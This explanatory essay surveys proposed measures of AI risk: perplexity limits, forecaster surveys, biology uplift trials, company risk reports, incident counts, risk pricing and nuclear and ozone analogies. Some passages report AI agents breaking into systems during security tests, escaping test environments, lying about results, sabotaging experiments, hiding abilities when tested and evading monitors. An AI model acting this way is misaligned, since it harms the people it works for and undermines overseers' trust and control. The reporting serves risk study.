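In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of exam questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage it has not seen before and records the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The usual form is the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

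If a model gives the three tokens in a phrase probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is 0.77. Perfect prediction would score zero, so lower is better. Developers also call this number pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning begins.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. If that is right, progress in prediction should come before surprising new capabilities. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach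 a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader political case for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The companies would loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared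 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This argument treats capability like a greenhouse gas, as a danger whatever goals the AI has.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post that called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

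Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a sentence equally well, with the logarithms adding up to 12 for each, but if one developer splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 16, the models' scores would be 1.2 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and an outside body could test every company on the same text.

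Cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice a trick that crude, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm.

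### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains.

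Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show the gap. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability, not its maximum.

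Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Someone watching only perplexity would have missed the rise of reasoning models. A carbon account that covered chimneys but not leaking gas pipes would have a similar gap, but limiting chimney emissions does not make the leaks bigger. A limit on pretraining, by contrast, would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also relays Anthropic's worry that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

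Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The disagreement is therefore mostly about which other measurements to use and how much weight to give them. Faisal reports that Kaplan suggested three: a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index; tests of how easily a model can evade safety monitoring; and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Only the first measures capability, and Kaplan did not propose combining the three into one number.

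### Pacing development and judging research

Both companies want these measures for pacing, which means slowing or capping development until safety work catches up. A measure can serve that purpose without identifying which research is harmful. If danger begins when the frontier moves beyond what developers know how to handle, holding back the frontier gives them time, whichever papers moved it. Similarly, a cap on total emissions works without anyone tracing a flood to a power plant.

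The benefit of a pause depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose companies freeze capability for six months while their researchers keep finding better algorithms. If they then catch up with the old trend in one month, the world has had extra time to prepare but must absorb seven months of progress in one. Larsen and colleagues think such a pause is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.

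Companies could also slow down without measuring capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that they wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. An auditor would need to know when training ended and what the model did afterward, and somebody would still have to decide which models count as frontier.

A doctoral student choosing between two projects would get little help from any of these measures, and compute could mislead them. A method that trains the same model with half the compute looks clean, but it also lets people with smaller clusters build dangerous models. A study that trains hundreds of models to learn how they evade monitors uses a lot of compute, so it looks dirty even if it leads to better monitoring. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, among other figures, in *Measurements for understanding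 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such figures would help a regulator enforce a minimum share of compute for safety research, but not decide which experiments count as safety research.

RLHF would score exactly zero if research were judged by its effect on perplexity, because developers measure pretraining loss before they start collecting people's judgements of the model's answers. A capability index would reflect any improvement that RLHF made to test scores, but not whether the model had become more honest or better at flattering its users. If capability were counted as pollution, a method that stops criminals from stealing a model would score no better than a project that achieved nothing, because the model's answers to the benchmark questions would stay the same.

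## Can risk be estimated directly, as a probability, an uplift or a price?

If research were judged by an estimate of the danger itself, a method that stops criminals from stealing a model would get credit. The most direct way to estimate that danger is to ask people how likely a disaster is.

### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of a tournament held from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants went through four rounds of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accurate predictions and for arguments that improved other people's predictions.

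The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the institute's research director. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3 percent and 0.4 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

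The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

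In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. These are the median expert's forecasts of one caused by AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
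| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities, 62 and 70 percent, while the public gave 35 percent. The institute's published highlights give catastrophe forecasts only for experts, so they don't show whether experts and superforecasters have also moved closer on catastrophe risk, which divided them in 2022.

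The estimated probability depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 study in which 272 experts used a much looser definition: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause harm on that scale within five years. These estimates are compatible with the 1 percent or less in the table, because a $100 billion loss is far easier to cause than 800 million deaths.

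No group has a track record on questions like these. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, years before either group's median forecast. That counts against their forecasts of AI progress, but not necessarily against their estimates of how dangerous AI is. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn more once the questions about 2030 have answers, because it can then check whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk.

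### From a forecast to a research line

To score a research line this way, a forecaster has to give two probabilities and subtract:

score = chance of catastrophe with the research − chance of catastrophe without it

A negative score means the research is clean. Suppose a paper on training methods raises the chance of rapid AI progress by 0.1 percentage points. In the median expert forecast, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points of risk by 2100, so the paper's score is 0.001 × 8, or 0.008 percentage points. But forecasters answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10 percent, and nobody can distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 10.008 percent risk.

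The calculation also assumes that the faster progress causes all of the extra risk. The experts estimated only how dangerous a world with rapid progress would be, and such a world might differ in other ways, such as having more reckless companies. The same problem could make safety research look harmful. If governments fund safety only after frightening incidents, forecasters will expect more danger in worlds with a lot of safety funding.

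People who disagree about the overall risk can still agree on how to rank research methods. Suppose the concerned group and the sceptics agree that one method removes 1 percent of the total risk and another removes half a percent. The first method lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points on the concerned group's estimate and by 0.0012 percentage points on the sceptics', but both groups rank it first. Economists who disagree about the social cost of carbon can rank coal and wind for the same reason.

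The ranking breaks down if the groups expect different kinds of catastrophe. Suppose a method for making AI obey its user cuts the risk of losing control of AI by 10 percent, but raises the risk of deliberate misuse by 20 percent:

| | Share of risk from loss of control | Share from misuse | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 10% | −7% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 80% | +14% |

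The two forecasters agree on everything the method does but disagree about whether it is clean. To settle this, they would need evidence about particular dangers, which uplift studies try to provide.

### What a model adds to a person's abilities

An uplift study compares what people can do with an AI model and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the result as a ratio:

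uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. The comparison group can still use search engines and other ordinary tools, so the study also measures what people can do without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

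*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 chosen at random could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers.

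| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

The difference in the first row is five people against four, so it could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis, after seeing the data, that combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

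A trial of this size can rule out a large effect but can't measure a small one. If 6 percent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives about 36 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, and about 350 per group for a twofold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues use fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about, and the top of the trial's plausible range is well below that. This is evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists.

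Uplift comes closer to a measured externality than anything else proposed for AI. To turn it into an estimate of harm, an analyst needs three more numbers:

extra harm = attempts × success rate without AI × (uplift − 1) × damage per success

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a dangerous virus and one in a thousand would succeed without AI. An uplift of 1.42 adds 0.042 successes a year, or about one every 24 years. The trial's plausible range runs from 0.026 fewer successes a year to 0.162 more, so AI could either raise or lower the number. The success rate without AI matters as much as the uplift. A fivefold uplift from one in a million to five in a million is less dangerous than a twofold uplift from 10 percent to 20 percent. If nobody could succeed without AI but some people can with it, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given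 people a new ability.

Researchers could use the same design to score a safety method by adding a third group that uses the same models with the safety classifiers switched on. If uplift fell from 1.42 to 1.05, the classifiers would have removed most of it. But at the success rates in this trial, telling 1.42 from 1.05 would take thousands of volunteers. The result would also cover only one kind of harm, one set of models and one type of user. A skilled biologist might gain much more or much less from the same model than a novice would.

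Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they rely on safer tasks that may not predict the dangerous ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written questions and coding problems instead of laboratory work. These are cheaper to test but further from the harm. AI companies run uplift studies too, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the studies' tasks, scoring and reporting differ too much to compare the results.

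Human trials can also be too slow, because a new model can come out before researchers finish analysing a trial of the old one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason for caution. They chose models that did well on biology benchmarks for that reason, but the models gave novices only modest help.

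### Risk ratings and incident counts

AI companies have information that outside researchers lack, including tests of unreleased models and records of what their models do at work. But a rating such as Anthropic's "low" is informative only to the extent that the company can tell when the rating should be higher.

Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree with that rating for misalignment, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

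Their doubt about the methods matters a lot. Suppose a company would report "low" 90 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 percent of the time if it were high. Someone who started out thinking low and high risk equally likely should raise the probability of low risk only from 50 to 60 percent after a report of "low".

A rating can also be right when the argument for it is poor. Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, rated the risk from AI automating research as "very low", based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had relied on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

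Ratings of past risk can change too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic raised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing that a classifier had a gap that the company hadn't noticed for eleven months. A power company that found an old gas leak would also have to revise its past emissions, but it could estimate how much gas had escaped.

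Anyone can count incidents once they are public, so they seem more objective. Public databases collect them mostly from news stories and record what happened, who built and used the system, and who was harmed. The OECD's monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. These records help spot new kinds of failure, but they miss whatever journalists don't hear about, including most near misses inside companies. They also rarely show how often people used a system without trouble. If incidents double while use triples, the database makes the system look twice as dangerous, even though incidents per use have fallen by a third.

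Even a company searching its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August the company came across a fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

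Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, almost entirely because the wider search included many transcripts where a break-in was unlikely. An analyst could also reasonably count the four incidents as one faulty setup, because they all happened in tests built by the same partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation but mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

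Severity needs its own scale. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for how deceptive it was. An agent that openly breaks out of its test environment scores high on the first, while one that stays inside but lies about its results scores high on the second. Adding the two scores would require a judgment about how bad deception is relative to going beyond the user's intent.

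### Putting a price on the risk

Economists often put a price on a small risk of death, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so they would spend $100,000 to spare one person a 1 percent risk of dying. That is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones points out that a 1 percent risk from AI would therefore justify very large spending even if we ignored future generations.

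How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies:

share of income spent / share left to consume = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

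The full model gives a much higher answer, because Jones assumes there that money works better. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of that half. The country should then spend 15.8 percent of its income every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67. The answer changes a lot with the assumed risk:

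| Assumed risk over about a decade | Best spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of income, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

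He is open about this uncertainty, and his conclusion that the world probably spends too little holds across most of his assumptions. But it doesn't hold for every forecast in the debate. By a rule of thumb in the paper, spending stops being worthwhile in the main case when the risk is below about a third of a percent. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12 percent for the whole century would be below that even if all the risk arrived in the next decade. The concerned group's 20 percent is far above anything in the table.

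An analyst can use the same value of life to price a line of research. For 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of death by one in a million is worth 340 million × $10 million × 0.000001, or $3.4 billion. A paper that raised the risk by the same amount would do $3.4 billion of damage. To make this calculation, the analyst has to know whether the paper raised or lowered the risk, and by how much. A carbon price is easier to apply, because the analyst multiplies it by tonnes of emissions that a power company has already counted.

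An older estimate from an online forum was an attempt to price AI research the way people price carbon offsets. It started from a 2017 guess that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1 percent of the existential risk from AI. At that rate, removing all of it would cost $1 billion. Dividing this among the world's 20,000 or so AI researchers gave a charge of about $45,000 a year for each researcher hired (the rounded figures give $50,000). If a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year, a company could instead hire one for every two capabilities researchers.

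This method avoids putting a number on the risk of catastrophe, but it has to assume how much of that risk a given sum can remove. If $10 million removed 0.1 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent, the charge would be ten times as high. The method also assumes that the last 1 percent of the risk costs the same to remove as the first, which is unlikely, since funders presumably pay for the easiest work first. And a researcher who trains a model to spot tumours would pay as much as one who finds a faster way to train frontier models, so the charge would give nobody a reason to switch from dirty research to clean research.

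### Tracking several indicators

If no single estimate is good enough, companies and governments can track several measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They include the share of research spending that goes on compute, the time researchers spend checking AI's work, and the number of times AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

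One of their recommendations, which bears directly on clean and dirty research, is that companies compare how quickly AI is automating safety research and capabilities research. The easiest ways are to test models on both kinds of task and to survey both kinds of team. If AI doubles the output of a company's capabilities teams but raises that of its safety teams by only 50 percent, safety research moves 25 percent more slowly relative to capabilities research than it did before.

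Chan and colleagues expect such a gap because an automated researcher can tell whether a model got better at maths by checking its answers, but it is harder to tell whether a model became safer, especially if the model hides its misbehaviour. Current tests mostly cover software engineering, so researchers would first have to write more tests of safety work.

Surveys are easier to run but not very reliable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Most of the METR team thought the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figures differ partly because a researcher who writes code faster may still have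 to wait for a training run.

Comparing teams removes some of this error. If capabilities staff report a speed-up of 12 and safety staff report 6, both figures may be far too high, but capabilities staff are still probably gaining more. The comparison fails if one group has a stronger reason to exaggerate, for example if a safety team wants to show it is keeping up.

The metrics are also more informative together. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI's work needs and how much it gets. For example, a company's AI agents might produce 1,000 changes a week that need review, of which people check 800. A year later the agents produce 2,000, and better tools let people check 1,500. The number of checked changes has almost doubled, but the number of unchecked changes has risen from 200 to 500. If the company is also letting AI make more of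 its important decisions and finding more errors in AI's work, its managers have good reason to slow down, even without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

Outsiders may not see the figures. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors move faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A regulator could tell from the totals whether safety work was falling behind, but not which company or line of research was responsible.

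## Are ozone, nuclear safety or banking better comparisons than carbon?

Regulators also measure harms other than carbon emissions. Chemists rate a refrigerant by how much ozone it destroys, engineers estimate how often a reactor's core will overheat, and bank supervisors weight a loan by how likely the borrower is to default. Reactor accidents and banking crises are more like an AI catastrophe than gradual warming is, because they are rare disasters.

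### Rating chemicals against CFC-11

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) call arguably the most successful global environmental treaty in history.

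The treaty relied on the ozone depletion potential (ODP), a number that the atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles had introduced in 1981. Atkinson, Connell and colleagues, in *Halocarbon Ozone Depletion and Global Warming Potentials*, define it as a ratio:

ODP = ozone lost per kilogram of the chemical / ozone lost per kilogram of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore scores 1. HCFC-22, a common air-conditioning gas, scores only 0.04 to 0.06, mainly because its molecule contains a hydrogen atom. That lets natural chemicals in the lower atmosphere break most of it down before it reaches the ozone layer, whereas nothing there breaks down CFC-11.

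Under the protocol, a country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the chemical's ODP and adds the results. For example, 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which has an official ODP of 0.8, make 1,400 ODP tonnes. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their total for five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The country in this example could do that by keeping 700 tonnes of CFC-11 and giving up CFC-113, or by keeping all its CFC-113 and 300 tonnes of CFC-11. According to the factsheet *ODP values* (2016), countries also record the phase-out of HCFCs in ODP tonnes.

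Scientists could agree on these ratios while they still disagreed about the atmosphere. In the eight models that Atkinson and colleagues compared, the lifetime of CFC-11 ranged from 46 to 85 years, yet the ODP of CFC-12 was always 0.9 or 1.0. An error that affects both chemicals mostly cancels when one result is divided by the other.

An ozone-depletion-potential (ODP) tonne meets the six conditions about as well as a tonne of CO2 does. A few chemical companies made most of the supply, so governments could count production instead of tracking leaks. CFCs last long enough to spread around the world. More of them always means less ozone, and for small losses the damage is proportional to the amount.

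It also has the same weaknesses. The ODP describes long-run damage, so it understates the damage short-lived chemicals do in the first few decades. Suppose factories emit equal amounts of two gases every year, one lasting 100 years in the air and the other 5. After ten years, the air will hold 45 percent as much of the short-lived gas as of the long-lived one, but in the long run it will hold only 5 percent as much.

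The ODP also measures only one kind of harm. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and cars, has an ODP of zero, but each kilogram warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of CO2. Governments had to amend the protocol in 2016 to cut back such gases.

To copy the ozone depletion potential (ODP), AI researchers would need one mechanism that causes most of the danger and a fixed reference to compare against. Those who think general capability drives most AI risks already have a candidate, and could rate a training method by how much capability it adds compared with a standard method, without knowing how dangerous either method is. But some training methods help large models far more than small ones, so their scores would change with the size of the model, whereas CFC-11 has the same ODP whatever the size of the factory using it. Like any measure of capability,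 the rating would also leave out the effect of safeguards.

### Estimating how often a reactor will fail

Most reactors never have a serious accident, so nuclear engineers have no equivalent of a kilogram of CFC-11. Instead, they estimate the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that would damage the fuel badly enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped.

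The calculation uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken parts that could cause it. A full study contains a great many of both (Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*).

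Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. It has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and either is enough to cool the core. Both pumps need the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000:

chance that both pumps fail = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

chance that emergency cooling fails = 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

core damage frequency = 0.01 × 0.0014 = 0.000014 per year

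That is about one accident in 71,000 years. A real study adds up thousands of such sequences, but even this small example shows where to spend money. A third pump would reduce the frequency by 28 percent, while a second power supply would reduce it by 71 percent.

American engineers first did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Regulators later set targets, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites a US requirement that designs keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. This frequency is a proxy for the official US goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to people's other risks of sudden death, with a similar goal for cancer. Calculating those risks requires further models of how radiation escapes and who lives nearby. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a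 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the commission uses core damage because it is easier to compute.

The predictions look optimistic next to the accident record:

| Basis | One core damage accident per |
|---|---|
| Vendor's estimate for a new design, the EPR | 1.6 million reactor-years |
| Risk studies of US plants | 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years |
| World record, counting 3 accidents | About 5,000 reactor-years |
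| US record, 1 accident | 3,840 reactor-years |
| World record, counting 6 accidents | About 2,600 reactor-years |
| World record, counting 11 accidents | About 1,300 reactor-years |

The three world figures differ partly because analysts disagree about what to include. Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in 2011, counts as one accident in the first figure and as three in the others.

The average US plant in these studies would have an accident about once in 20,000 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the American record would be 17 percent, so the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is only weak evidence against the studies. The worldwide record is stronger evidence against them. At the same rate, fewer than one accident would be expected worldwide, but there have been six. Counting Fukushima as a single accident reduces the total to four, but the chance of four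 or more would still be below 1 percent.

Siu and colleagues reply that reactors around the world differ, and that operators made many improvements after past accidents. The US studies describe American plants as they are now, so they can be right even if older and foreign reactors were much more dangerous. Critics blame the method itself. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites researchers who found that such studies "dramatically" underestimate the risk. Waiting will not settle the dispute over new designs, because the world's roughly 440 reactors would need more than 3,600 years to accumulate 1.6 million years of operation.

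Even supporters treat the numbers as rough. For a single plant, the plausible range usually spans a factor of ten or more, and that excludes sabotage and most errors in the model. Estimates of a change in the frequency are more reliable than estimates of the frequency itself, because many of the same errors affect the figures before and after the change. So an engineer can be fairly confident that the second power supply is a better purchase than the third pump without knowing whether the plant will fail once in 20,000 years or once in 200,000.

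Core damage frequency meets some of the six conditions. Frequencies add up across plants, giving about a 0.5 percent chance per year of an accident somewhere in the United States. A higher frequency is always worse, and engineers can trace it to particular parts. But they have to estimate it instead of measuring it, and it doesn't account for radioactive waste or for the greater harm an accident does near a city than in a desert.

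### A fault tree for AI

To use the reactor method, AI researchers would need to know how an AI system can fail, how often each part fails and which failures tend to happen together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) think the method fits AI poorly without major changes, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail, and its reasoning is hard to inspect.

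Connections between failures are another problem. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current AI risk models treat the quantities as independent. In the reactor example, an engineer who overlooked the shared power supply would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 3.5. An AI model may also hide its abilities during a test, whereas a pump works the same way during an inspection as on any other day.

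*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges these problems but argues that the method can be adapted for AI. In one arrangement it suggests, developers map the steps from a hazard to the harm and estimate each step's probability. Independent experts check the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose broad bands instead of exact probabilities. One of their formulas is:

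chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance someone misuses it × chance the misuse causes harm

If the three chances are 20, 5 and 1 percent, multiplying them gives one in 10,000. But if each could be three times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from one in 370 to one in 270,000, so giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure.

Researchers have made the most progress on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of models that estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. If AI raises all four by 20 percent, expected damage roughly doubles. Some of the inputs come from experts, who look at the hacking tasks an AI model can solve and estimate how much the model would help a real attacker. It will get harder to estimate what attackers could do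 without AI as almost all of them come to use it.

These models could help a funder rank two safeguards against the same attack, because a safeguard that halves attackers' success rate also halves the expected damage, however large that damage is. They are much less useful for judging a new training method, which could affect every attack they include, as well as many dangers that nobody has modelled.

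Touzet and colleagues also point out that safety-critical industries don't rely on probabilities alone. An airliner must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is, and engineers can show from the design that it will. AI developers can't yet give similar guarantees, because nobody designed the inner workings of their models piece by piece, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on provably safe AI.

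### Deciding how much risk to accept

A core damage frequency is useful to a regulator who has decided what frequency is too high. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those four industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers must show they meet it. AI companies have mostly set their own limits, and loosely. New laws have started to change this, but Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

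Other industries' limits can at least show what a strict standard would look like. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. In the 2026 survey, experts' median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

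Such a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, so each person's yearly risk of dying in one, averaged over 24 years, would be at least one in 24,000 with slow progress and one in 4,800 with rapid progress. The slow-progress risk is between the two British limits, and the rapid-progress risk is about twice the level regulators call unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because the British limits apply to one plant, while the forecasts cover the whole AI industry and are little more than educated guesses.

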